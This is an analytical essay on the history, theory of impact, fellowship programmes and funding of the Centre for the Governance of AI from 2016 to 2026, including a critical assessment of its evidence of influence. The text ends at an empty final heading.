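# The Centre for the Governance of AI: its theory of impact and its strategy, 2016 to 2026

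## Origins and long-range research, 2016 to 2020

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit think tank with offices in London and Washington, DC. It studies AI governance, meaning the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. GovAI describes its mission as helping decision-makers in government and industry through the arrival of advanced AI. It does research to inform their decisions and runs fellowships and visiting posts to train people whom governments and companies might hire. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded GovAI at Yale in 2016, and it spent its first five years inside universities.

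A theory of impact sets out the steps by which an organisation's work should lead to better outcomes. GovAI doesn't regulate or build AI systems, so one of its papers matters only if somebody reads it (or hires its author), decides something differently as a result, and gets a better outcome than they otherwise would have. Any of those steps can fail without the researchers noticing, whereas a charity that hands out malaria nets can at least count the nets. An organisation that hasn't thought the steps through has no good way to choose between a journal article and a briefing for a minister, or between writing and teaching, and its funders don't know what to check.

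### From Yale to Oxford

At Yale, Dafoe researched peace between great powers. He also held a research post at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute where the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked on *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. Stanford's security centre, CISAC, listed both posts in its notice for an early talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*. The research of these years was long-range. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked what public policy should aim for if superintelligent machines arrived. They wrote the first version in 2016, when the most impressive AI systems "were more or less toys", as GovAI's present director, Ben Garfinkel, put it in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

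From 2017 the Oxford work continued as the Governance of AI Program. In 2018 it became the Center (later Centre) for the Governance of AI, still within the Future of Humanity Institute and under Dafoe. He wrote in GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* that the new name was a way to signal its past and planned growth. The Centre then had five full-time researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute had recently won £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became GovAI's largest funder.

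This is why GovAI's documents give different starting dates. Garfinkel counts from the Yale group when he writes in GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* that the organisation has pursued its mission since 2016. Other documents use 2018, when the Oxford centre became the first body with the present name. The 2018 change was largely one of name, so 2016 is the more useful date for following the ideas.

### A map of the questions

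*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out a research agenda of just over fifty pages, meant to orient researchers who were new to the subject. It distinguished AI safety, which studies how to build the systems, from AI governance, which studies the institutions around the people who build and use them. To show why governance research mattered, Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, a year from then, a leading AI lab concludes that one big push would give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. The field's task was to have advice ready for that lab and for the governments watching it.

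The agenda has three main parts, and Dafoe explained them by comparison with building a city:

- **The technical landscape** covers what AI could do, how fast it might improve and how hard it is to make safe. For the city, these are matters like the price and strength of steel.
- **AI politics** covers what companies, governments and publics want, and how their rivalry could leave all of them worse off. A city has its developers, residents and businesses.
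- **AI ideal governance** asks what everyone would build if they managed to cooperate, which for the city means the master plan.

The technical part includes the question of how far outsiders could observe whether an AI system is safe. The answer matters for international agreements, because one that depends on inspection won't work if inspectors can't tell whether a system is safe. The political part includes the question of under what circumstances a state would take control of AI research or close it off.

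Dafoe deliberately did not rank the questions. He thought the community had a vast range of work to do, and that individuals should choose work that suited their skills and interests. He gave the same advice in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), saying that nobody yet knew the core problems precisely enough to send everyone after one of them. That seems reasonable for a field of a few dozen people. It also makes the early strategy hard to fault, because almost any competent paper on AI and politics would fit it. The one firm restriction was a focus on extreme risks. Dafoe justified this partly by his audience, which consisted of scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme stakes, many of them in the effective altruism movement.

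### What the group produced

The team grew slowly. The figures below come from the 2018 report, from GovAI's *Annual Report 2019* and from GovAI's *Annual Report 2020*.

| Year | Core researchers | Affiliates and collaborators | Research output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 5 | number not given | more than 10 outputs of all kinds |
| 2019 | 7 | 16 | 1 major report, 9 academic publications |
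| 2020 | 9 | 21 | 2 major reports, 15 academic publications |

Adding the yearly totals would count five conference papers twice. They appear in the lists for both 2019 and 2020 because the conference accepted them in one year and met in the next. Some entries are also only partly GovAI's work. Researchers at OpenAI led *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which is on the 2020 list. Three of its 59 authors were GovAI researchers and six were affiliates.

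The group covered a wide range of subjects for nine people. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about AI and who should manage it. Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe asked what makes an asset "strategic" enough to deserve the attention of a head of government. Garfinkel examined whether economic history gives reason to expect explosive growth. Dafoe and three other political scientists argued that women's suffrage helps explain why democracies rarely fight each other. That paper continued his Yale research and has no obvious connection to AI. In his director's note, Dafoe defended the variety by arguing that the group should acquire a diverse portfolio of expertise because nobody knew what shape the problem would take. He referred readers to the essay on theory of impact that he published the same year.

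A list of publications is weak evidence of influence, though. GovAI has claimed that two of these projects each led to a specific real-world result, in quite different ways.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any profits so big that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. Under the post that launched the full report, *FHI Report*, a reader noted that Bostrom had already mentioned the idea in *Superintelligence*. O'Keefe and colleagues added a detailed design and a legal argument that American company directors may sign such a commitment.

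A company has to make the promise early, while its chance of a windfall is tiny and it gives up little by signing, because a company already collecting a windfall would have strong reason to refuse. The amount it owes depends on its profits as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of that output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%.

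*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion. The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion), for a total of $488.12 billion a year. If it has only a 1% chance of ever earning that much, and future payments are discounted at about 10% a year, the expected cost today is roughly $650 million. A large technology company could afford that, though it is some 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year.

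O'Keefe and colleagues granted that taxing such profits might be better overall, but argued that a clause needs the consent of individual firms rather than political majorities, and that it could send money across borders, which national taxes mostly don't do. They also worried about evasion and conceded that the clause alone probably could not deal with a company determined to break its commitments. A commenter on the launch post argued that many projects would never start, because a project with a 20% return would yield about 5% after corporate tax and the clause's top rate. The post's author accepted that the clause would discourage some innovation but thought the benefits probably outweighed the loss.

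When the report came out, the Future of Humanity Institute announced that the team would spend the following months working with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a body that develops guidance for the AI industry. At the end of 2020, GovAI wrote that the project had "inspired" the Partnership to launch its AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative.

The Partnership's own documents support less than that. Klinova (2020) announced the initiative on 23 June in *What's the responsibility of the AI industry*. The Partnership on AI's full statement does not mention GovAI or the clause, although it includes endorsements from OpenAI's policy director and from the economist Anton Korinek, a GovAI affiliate. A year later, in Partnership on AI's *PAI Launches New Phase of Shared Prosperity Initiative*, Klinova said the inspiration came from the leaders who had joined the steering committee. Korinek is one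 of them, so some influence may have come through him. But the initiative proposes a different remedy. According to Partnership on AI's *Shared Prosperity Initiative*, it aims to get companies to build AI that improves the job prospects of workers with little formal education, and it does not include dividing up windfall profits. The clause does appear later, in the reference list of Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity*.

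Sources outside GovAI support the planned contact, the shared people and a citation. Only GovAI claims that the clause started the initiative, and it named no developer that had signed such a clause. Other nonprofits have taken up the idea more visibly. The Future of Life Institute has worked on the design of a "Windfall Trust" to hold such money for everyone on earth. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* treats the clause as the prominent proposal and seeks to improve on it by spreading the opportunity to benefit from AI before the profits accumulate.

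### Cooperative AI and its foundation

Dafoe, Edward Hughes and six colleagues wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) for computer scientists. Many problems, from driving on a motorway to arms control, depend on whether the parties can find a way to make all of them better off. The paper argued that AI researchers should treat cooperation as a research area of its own, and build machines that can cooperate and help people to cooperate.

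GovAI wrote the paper with researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Six of the eight authors worked there, according to the affiliations in GovAI's 2020 report, and one of those six was also a GovAI affiliate. The acknowledgments thank DeepMind's multi-agent team for feedback and GovAI for its seminars. The paper was part of a larger effort, which included a workshop on the subject at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop's organisers had been circulating a statement of its aims since June 2020, six months before the paper came out.

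In its report for 2021, GovAI wrote that the paper had "resulted in" a new $15 million foundation to support research on cooperative intelligence. The Cooperative AI Foundation does exist, but it was the paper's lead author, Allan Dafoe, who helped to set it up, rather than an outsider inspired by the paper. The Oxford Martin School's profile *Allan Dafoe* lists him as one of its founders and a trustee. The effect is still real, and arguably more solid than anything the Windfall Clause achieved, because a foundation can pay for research for years. But the sum and the causal claim are GovAI's, and nobody can say how much the paper itself contributed, since a workshop, a DeepMind team and a determined founder were all working towards the same end.

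### Advice to governments before 2021

GovAI's scholars were giving policy advice on a small scale from the start, before the policy work of its later years. The mission on GovAI's *About us* page of January 2019 already included advising decision-makers through policy engagement. Around the same time, in the slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe added policy as a fourth part to the three in his agenda. By policy he meant turning long-term goals into concrete near-term actions.

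In 2018 Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and the team joined working groups at the Partnership on AI. GovAI reported that in 2019 Peter Cihon led a joint submission to the US government on technical standards for AI, and that Jeffrey Ding and Helen Toner testified to Congress about AI in China. Training also began that summer with the first GovAI Fellowship, which drew more than 250 applications for five places.

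In 2020 Stefan Torges, Markus Anderljung and the rest of the GovAI team answered the European Commission's consultation on its White Paper on AI, an early step towards European regulation. They focused on the Commission's proposed "ecosystem of trust" and argued that its measures could reduce risks to Europeans' safety and rights. GovAI listed the submission among its opinion articles, blog posts and other public work, and reported no response from the Commission.

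## Dafoe's 2020 account of how research has an effect

In September 2020 Dafoe published *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, an essay on why the subject deserved money and people and how research on it could do good. He wrote mainly for longtermists, who hold that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Many of them worry most about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Dafoe shared this worry, but he thought longtermists tended to imagine too few ways for AI to cause such a disaster. He also thought many people were mistaken about what makes research valuable.

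### Three perspectives on advanced AI

Many longtermists came to the field through what Dafoe called the superintelligence perspective. They picture one or a few AI agents far more capable than any human, perhaps arriving suddenly because an AI system improves its own design. Such agents could take control away from humanity altogether. On this view, people have to work out how to make superintelligence safe, stop rival developers from cutting corners in a race to build it, and settle how the winner should control it and share what it produces. Dafoe called this last task constitution design.

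Anyone who holds this view has good reason to focus on the few groups likely to build the machine. The priority is to help those groups have a good culture, a sound organisation and enough safety expertise before they build it.

In the ecology perspective, a large and varied population of AI systems together outperforms people at the tasks that matter, with no single dominant agent. Some of the systems are agents, and others are more like services or companies. One of Dafoe's examples is Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which machine workers displace humans economically, but there is no particular day on which superintelligence takes over. Another is Eric Drexler's argument that developers are more likely to build many narrow superhuman services than one general mind, and that the services would be easier to make safe.

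Dafoe thought most economists and policy analysts were closest to a general-purpose technology perspective, in which AI resembles steam power, electricity or the computer. Even fairly ordinary systems, with no superhuman abilities, could make repression easier for governments, reduce workers' share of income, concentrate markets in a handful of firms or make nuclear deterrence less stable.

If either of these two views is right, the danger has many sources and there are many ways to reduce it. Existing institutions would do much to shape the outcome. An AI lab's safety team can do little about undersea sensors that reveal where a rival keeps its missile submarines, so the field would need people who understand navies, labour markets and competition law.

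### Structural risk

Discussions of AI risk usually deal with misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system does harm that its developers could have foreseen or prevented. In both cases a person or group could have averted the harm by being better motivated, more careful or more competent. Dafoe argued that much of the harm from technology instead arises from competition, incentives or institutions, so there may be no last moment at which one sensible engineer could have stopped it. He called such harms structural risks, an idea he had set out with Remco Zwetsloot in 2019. The combustion engine, for example, contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change, and it is hard to find one culprit for any of them.

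Dafoe argued that inequality and political polarisation can matter even to a longtermist who thinks they won't end humanity, because they can be risk factors, which raise the chance of catastrophe indirectly. Somebody who wants to prevent cancer deaths may do more by reducing smoking than by improving chemotherapy. Similarly, AI could shift military power so quickly that a war starts, or help a dictatorship become permanent. It could also make the large democracies worse at deliberating, just when they need to make decisions about AI.

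His most general example was value erosion. Developers in a close race may sacrifice safety to win, and by the same logic competitors may sacrifice anything else they care about, such as privacy or equality. A reader objected that competition often improves safety, since parents will pay more for a safe car seat, and that the trouble comes from harm to third parties. Dafoe answered that he meant the developer's own safety (and maybe the world's), not the customer's. He defined competitive pressure as the slope of the line relating a developer's spending on winning to its chance of winning, with its rival's spending held fixed. If the contest is a lottery, or one side is far ahead, the slope is flat and extra effort doesn't help. If the two are close, the slope can be steep, and moving money from safety to speed gives a real advantage. Each side's gain is also the other's loss, so together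 they invest more in winning than would be best for both. He agreed that harm to outsiders can make the race much worse. It seems right to me that the race alone can produce recklessness and that harm to outsiders makes it a problem for everyone.

### A Metropolis and not an Island

Dafoe saw value in all three perspectives and was very unsure which dynamics would matter most, so he recommended a broad portfolio of research. He also thought the community of people worried about long-term AI risk should become a "Metropolis", with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island".

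He admitted that this made it harder to decide what to fund. Someone who gives every topic some weight has more to compare than someone who dismisses most of them, and the essay, like the 2018 agenda, offers no ranking. One reader asked what a government crash programme to build superintelligence had in common with policies to protect equality, apart from neither being a technical problem. Another commenter replied that nobody yet knew which problems were most pressing and that people would specialise later. That reply is honest, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two proposals when there is only enough money for one.

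In a later chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe came closer to a criterion. He recommended "scalable governance", meaning work on today's pressing problems that will also be useful against extreme ones later. He kept the concept of structural risk but replaced the three perspectives with three lenses: AI as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology. Each of these categories is roughly a special case of the one before.

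### Assets and decisions

In the second half of the 2020 essay, Dafoe proposed a two-stage model of how research has an effect, the asset-decision model. In the first stage, research creates assets. In the second, someone makes a very important decision, and the research has an effect if those assets help that person decide well. The decision-maker could be an AI researcher, an activist, a chief executive, a general or a head of state. Dafoe's list of assets includes technical solutions and strategic insights, which can go into a paper. It also includes a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative worldview, competent and well-motivated advisers, and the credibility and connections that get those advisers a hearing.

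People disagree about which assets are worth funding. On the product model, research is valuable mainly because it answers specific important questions. This model suits applied work on a well-defined problem, such as Dafoe's example of research towards a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knows what the product is. He thought the model was popular partly because researchers win grants by promising concrete results and advance their careers by publishing them.

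On the field-building model, most of the value of research lies in the people involved and how the work affects them. A project may bring an economist or a China specialist into the field, or make a researcher more competent in ways that don't show up in a paper. It may give a thoughtful person enough prestige that others listen to them. Senior people can also use research projects to identify good junior people, train them and place them in jobs.

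Dafoe guessed that written findings account for only about a fifth of the value of AI governance research, and the other assets for the rest. For AI safety research, he guessed that the share was higher, though still less than half. He didn't explain the difference, but the reason is presumably that a safety technique works whoever applies it, while political advice has to fit a particular situation.

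Dafoe presented the 80% as his own estimate and gave no data or method for it, and it isn't obvious how to measure it. If officials listen to an expert because she wrote a good paper, the paper and her reputation produced the effect together, and no natural rule divides the credit between them. Dafoe said that researchers have an incentive to oversell their products, but the director of a research centre also has an incentive to say that most of its value lies outside its publications. I would take the number to mean "most" and nothing more exact.

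Dafoe limited the claim in a footnote. He wrote that the product model becomes more appropriate as particular governance problems become clear and urgent and need a written solution. In the extreme case, someone has to draft the constitution of an important new institution. The text would then matter a lot, although he thought the drafters' unwritten knowledge would still be critical. His estimate therefore applies to a young field with vague problems. By his reasoning, the written share should rise once governments and companies start asking for draft rules.

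Dafoe still thought most people should probably concentrate on good research products. Governments take much the same approach to basic science. They award grants on the merits of the research, but justify the spending to the public largely by its by-products, such as trained scientists and new businesses. These by-products depend on the research being good. A fellowship that taught people to look authoritative without making them solve difficult problems would give decision-makers worse and probably more confident advisers.

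### The atomic bomb as a test case

To show why expertise might outlast any plan, Dafoe considered a case in which countries need to agree on international control of AI. He predicted that a blueprint written many years in advance would almost certainly fail, because the range of possible situations is too large. He still thought trying to write one was worthwhile, and quoted Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". He had learned a good deal about the problem that he could not easily write down but could use when a particular situation arose.

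Dafoe's historical example was nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells's 1913 sketch of atomic bombs helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee that the world would need some form of global control. But when governments tried to arrange it in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on things Wells could not have known, such as Soviet spying, quarrels over Eastern Europe, the rules of the new United Nations and the personalities of Truman and Stalin.

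The most serious American proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. Its drafters thought inspections would not be enough, so they wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. Dafoe credited the report to the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and J. Robert Oppenheimer. Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the report, citing the historian Alex Wellerstein, also gives Oppenheimer a central place. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, nearly stopped the report from being written. The financier Bernard Baruch rewrote the proposal before presenting it to the United Nations. He removed the veto on atomic matters, added swift punishment for violators and required a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The Soviet Union answered with a plan under which America would destroy its bombs first.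 In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's version, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions in effect killed it.

Dafoe concluded that useful intervention would have required experts on a wide range of subjects who were ready to adapt what they knew and were trusted by the people "in the room".

Six months later GovAI published a much longer study of the same episode, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which found a good deal of support for this view of experts. Oppenheimer had to teach the other members of the drafting group how atomic energy worked before he could lead the writing. Scientists warned that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years, while Groves usually said twenty. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. Many American officials thought the ruined Soviet economy could not bear the cost of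 a bomb. Carl Shulman pointed out to Zaidi and Dafoe that Soviet output in 1946 was roughly 14 times the total cost of the Manhattan Project. A prepared adviser could have attempted that calculation at the time.

The same history shows that people can be right and still have little influence. Secrecy rules kept Bush, Szilard and others from contesting Groves's forecast inside the government. Oppenheimer made a poor impression on Truman at their first private meeting, and Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policymaking. The scientists were unhappy when Truman appointed Baruch, but they had no effective response ready because none of them belonged to the president's inner circle.

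Experts also gave bad advice. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how the Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing another isotope into nuclear fuel so that countries could safely keep it for power stations but could not readily make a bomb from it. The idea was speculative and did not work out, and Zaidi and Dafoe think people could plausibly have foreseen this. Other scientists criticised it soon after the plan became public, as did General Groves, who had tried to keep Oppenheimer's group from being appointed. Oppenheimer was about as well prepared as an expert could be, but Groves had better judgement on this point.

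Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced international control, which is their most awkward finding for the 2020 essay. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like an existential threat in Moscow. Only very different circumstances could have changed the result, such as less conflict between the two powers in Europe and Asia, or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

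So in the episode Dafoe chose to show the value of prepared experts, they could improve the proposal but probably not the result. Experts may matter more in crises whose outcome is less settled, though nobody knows beforehand which those will be. Zaidi and Dafoe warned that the case is a single observation and that AI differs from nuclear weapons in many ways. Private companies build most AI, and outsiders can verify nuclear activities more easily than AI development. But Zaidi and Dafoe also judged that relations between today's great powers were much less zero-sum than those between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946.

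### Getting into the room, and knowing whether it helped

The essay lists trusted access among the things to build, but it doesn't explain how an academic gets it. In a comment, a researcher at Cambridge, where two centres worked on similar questions, offered a four-part strategy: understand the risks, develop solutions with policymakers and technologists, implement them through extensive engagement, and build the field. The commenter thought this had a lot in common with the field-building model, but it differs in treating the effort to influence decisions as a separate job. On Dafoe's account, researchers could accumulate assets for years on the assumption that decision-makers will eventually turn to them. Decision-makers may turn to someone else, as they did in 1946 when they chose Baruch rather than the scientists.

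Dafoe's later career suggests that he came to think access was worth seeking directly. He left the directorship of GovAI for DeepMind, and later explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He had been informally advising two of the company's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and found that he could do more from inside, where he understood the decisions they faced and could reach more of the people making them. He had also concluded from history that a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals at pivotal moments. This led him to add a route to impact that the 2020 essay hardly discusses: strengthening decision-makers who are already wise and careful. This route requires an adviser who can judge character well, and an employee's opinion of his bosses is not the best evidence of their character.

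Funders have a different problem. They can read a paper, but they can't easily tell whether a researcher's judgement improved or whether talking to her changed how a minister thought. They can count the people who move into influential jobs, but a job only gives someone the chance to offer advice, which may be good or bad. They can't see all the written work either. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later literature review, estimates that it covers at best about 70% of the work on many questions, and notes that a significant part of the key work is unpublished. The essay's only answer is the comparison with basic science, which governments can defend by pointing to centuries of results that a field as new as AI governance doesn't have.

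In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe also considered what would have happened without technical safety research. He suggested that the market might have produced the same methods a couple of years later. He still considered safety research a very good bet, but thought people should look for work that the market would not do in time. The same question applies to advisers. If GovAI had not trained a particular official, the government would have hired somebody else, and the value of the training is the difference between that person and the official GovAI trained.

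Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years has a more basic reason to reject the strategy. A student who enters the field today may need a decade to become a trusted adviser, so on this view the money should go to the leading developers now. Dafoe agreed that the more weight a person gives to a sudden arrival, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the cutting edge of AI and on safety. He replied only that the perspectives are compatible, since even a superintelligence would emerge into a world of governments, markets and armies that somebody needs to understand. That is a good reason to keep some breadth, but it doesn't establish how much, so a person who is confident of a fast arrival can accept the whole essay and still fund something else.

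Dafoe's own move to DeepMind is what someone with the superintelligence perspective would recommend, but he did not adopt the rest of that outlook. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its operators intend, would not be enough for a good outcome, because rival great powers could each have aligned systems and use them against one another. If countries could coordinate, however, they could live with only partly aligned AI by using it only as far as was safe.

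## Independence and the growth of training, 2021 to 2026

Dafoe's move to DeepMind also ended GovAI's time at Oxford. The university said he could not hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment there. The group had already considered becoming a nonprofit to reduce its administrative work and try new activities, according to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. By then, most of its members worked at other universities, companies or think tanks anyway.

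That announcement described Dafoe as a future co-leader, but by the time GovAI relaunched he had the smaller role of President, advising and collaborating on research. Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, ran the organisation as Acting Director. In his note for 2021, Garfinkel wrote that GovAI had raised $3.8 million and now had more freedom in hiring, fundraising and designing programmes. Dafoe had argued in 2020 that most of the value of research lies in the people it develops, and Garfinkel wanted to use the new freedom to expand field-building. The ideas included an annual conference, research prizes for students and possibly scholarships, and GovAI said it would drop whatever didn't seem to work. Open Philanthropy contributed $2,537,600 over two years for research and a "talent pipeline" into the field.

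GovAI was still not a separate charity. It had a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that took legal responsibility for it and handled its money. The sponsor was first the Centre for Effective Altruism and then Effective Ventures, the group to which that centre belonged. Effective Ventures' trustees had the final say over GovAI, whose advisory board could only make recommendations. GovAI separated from Effective Ventures in 2024, as its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes. It set up an American charity and a British company that the charity controls, turned the advisory board into a board of directors, and more than doubled its operations team to do the work Effective Ventures had done.

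### How the training works

GovAI's main programme is the Seasonal Fellowship, a three-month post for people new to AI governance or moving into it from a neighbouring field. It grew out of the small summer fellowship of 2019. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) says that one early cohort had four people and very little structure, and credits the research manager Emma Bluemke with turning the fellowship into an organised course.

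Applicants now go through four stages, starting with a written application. Those GovAI selects take an automated assessment of about 20 minutes, followed by a paid remote work test and then an interview. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* lists what the selectors want: clear reasoning and writing, useful expertise, good judgement about which research is worth doing, and a willingness to take criticism and admit uncertainty. No particular degree is necessary. Fellows in London receive £12,000 and a desk in GovAI's office.

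Each fellow has a supervisor from GovAI or its network, whom they meet weekly. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before they settle on a project, which may lead to a journal article, a report for officials or a newspaper opinion piece. They also attend seminars, question invited experts and comment on one another's drafts. Placement support at the end consists mostly of career advice and introductions.

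The Research Scholar post lasts a year and gives more freedom. Scholars can do research, advise policymakers or start their own projects. GovAI supported 14 of them in 2024 and 15 in 2025. It also arranges temporary placements in public bodies for scholars who want direct policy experience. Hosts have included the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries.

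Lennart Heim went through nearly all of this. He joined a Winter Fellowship with limited experience, became a Research Scholar and then a staff researcher, and specialised in compute governance, the use of computing hardware as a lever for AI policy. After about two years he left to lead a technical governance workstream at RAND, a large American policy research organisation. GovAI wrote that policymakers regularly sought his advice, and called him "in many ways an advertisement" for its training. His career shows that a newcomer can become a recognised specialist by this route, but GovAI picked the example because it went well. Heim also chose a subject in which governments were about to take a strong interest, and it's hard to say how much of his success came from that choice rather than the training.

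### Growth

The numbers below come from GovAI's reports. The spending figures cover the whole organisation, including research, so dividing them by the number of fellows would not give the cost of training each fellow.

| Year | Seasonal Fellows | Applications | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 12 | not given | not given |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | $3.9 million |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | $6.07 million |
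| 2025 | 74 or 81 | 18,000 | $11.9 million |

For 2025, GovAI reported 74 fellows in the director's note and 81 in the chapter on training, without explaining the difference. The figure of 81 fits GovAI's stated growth rate of 125% and its plan to grow by nearly 25% in 2026, to about 100 fellows. Both figures exceed the target of just over 60 that GovAI had set a year earlier.

Applications rose much faster than places. If the applications in each row were for that year's places, GovAI accepted about one applicant in 28 in 2023 and one in 270 in 2024. GovAI took the jump as a sign of growing interest in the field, and noticed more mid- and late-career applicants. Growing interest must explain some of the rise, but a written application takes little effort and many applicants probably apply to several similar programmes, so 18,000 applications don't mean that 18,000 people are about to work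 on AI governance.

The first fellowship in Washington began in October 2025. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* has the same format as the London one, with a supervisor and a research project of the fellow's choice, but is aimed at American policy. GovAI presents the 2027 edition as bipartisan. In 2025 GovAI ran a twelve-week part-time policy course, which sixteen people completed. A version for American officials and think-tank staff was due to run from September to December 2026.

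A bigger change in 2026 was the Applied Track, a version of the London fellowship for people who don't want to be researchers. GovAI had concluded that the field was short of communications and operations staff, programme managers and people who deal with policymakers. The projects listed in GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* include organising an event and writing a communications strategy for a new AI safety organisation. Dafoe's argument for field-building doesn't quite cover the track, because Applied fellows do no research in the usual sense. The case for it is instead that organisations in the field struggle to fill such jobs.

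By late 2026, GovAI was reporting more than one hundred participants a year in the full-time fellowship, so it seems to have met its target. Its staff list had fifteen Research Scholars and one Senior Research Scholar, below the 18 to 20 it hoped to support over the year, though the list excludes anyone who had already left. GovAI was also recruiting Entrepreneurs-in-Residence, who get a year's salary and $150,000 in seed money from partner funders to start a new organisation.

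### Evidence from alumni

In GovAI's first comprehensive alumni survey, in 2024, the average respondent estimated that the three-month fellowship had brought their career forward by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. In 2025, GovAI reported that about 60% of alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance one year after finishing. Most of the others were in graduate school, temporary roles or other fields, which in GovAI's count included AI safety.

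Respondents could only say that a fellowship saved them a year by guessing how their careers would have gone without it, and people who enjoyed a programme and made friends through it are likely to imagine a slower career. The 50% figure is less reliable still, because impact has no standard unit. One fellow may have been thinking of seniority and another of lives saved. GovAI didn't publish how many alumni replied, and those who had left the field had less reason to reply. A few very high answers could also raise an average. The answers still have some value, because alumni do know who introduced them to their employer. Many credited the contacts they made, which led GovAI to plan more alumni events.

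The 60% figure is firmer, since a job is easier to check than an impact. But GovAI accepts a tiny fraction of applicants and chooses them for abilities that employers in the field also want, so many would have found such jobs anyway. If 50% of equally good applicants who missed a place had AI governance jobs a year later, the fellowship would have moved about one fellow in ten into the field. If 60% of them did, it would have moved nobody, although it might still have made its fellows better at the work.

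GovAI has published no such comparison, but it is well placed to make one. It could track applicants who reached the final interview, and compare those who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one. It could also choose between the closest candidates by lottery, so that the two groups differed only by chance. Some of those who missed out would join a rival fellowship, so the comparison would measure GovAI against the next best option, which is more useful to a donor deciding which programme to fund than a comparison with no fellowship at all.

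The best outside data have the same gap. Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, 118 of them from GovAI, for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* About a fifth of the GovAI group had also done another of the nine fellowships, and 10.2% had done one after GovAI. Clay thought repeat fellowships looked inefficient, but a commenter replied that some career changes take six months instead of three. Across all nine programmes, roughly 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety.

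This is higher than GovAI's 60%, but Clay's figure covers AI safety in general, while GovAI's covers only longer-term governance roles. Clay also found people through LinkedIn, where someone who left the field may not mention an old fellowship, and admitted to "eyeballing" who counted as working in AI safety. He described counterfactual impact, meaning what the fellowship changed, as the remaining question and asked for help answering it. GovAI built its first full database of alumni careers in 2025. The database will give better counts, but without data on rejected applicants it will not show what the fellowship changed.

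### Reliance on one main funder

GovAI's expansion has depended heavily on one donor, Open Philanthropy, which lists ten grants to GovAI from 2020 to February 2025, totaling about $13 million. GovAI's spending nearly doubled in 2025, and the list doesn't cover most of that year, so it doesn't show the donor's current share. GovAI named Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as its main funders for 2025, but didn't give amounts.

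The donor might leave, and researchers might avoid conclusions the donor would dislike, even if nobody asks them to. In its reports, GovAI discusses the first danger as a matter of organisational resilience but says little about the second. It has also been slow to address the first. In its report on 2023, GovAI expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024, and in the next report it expected to hire one in 2025. Its 2026 staff list still includes nobody with a fundraising title.

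Coefficient Giving and Longview, which both fund GovAI, have also submitted projects for Applied Track fellows, so some fellows may spend their three months working for one of GovAI's funders. This is fairly normal in a small field, but it makes it harder for GovAI to criticise either organisation impartially.

### Ties to AI companies

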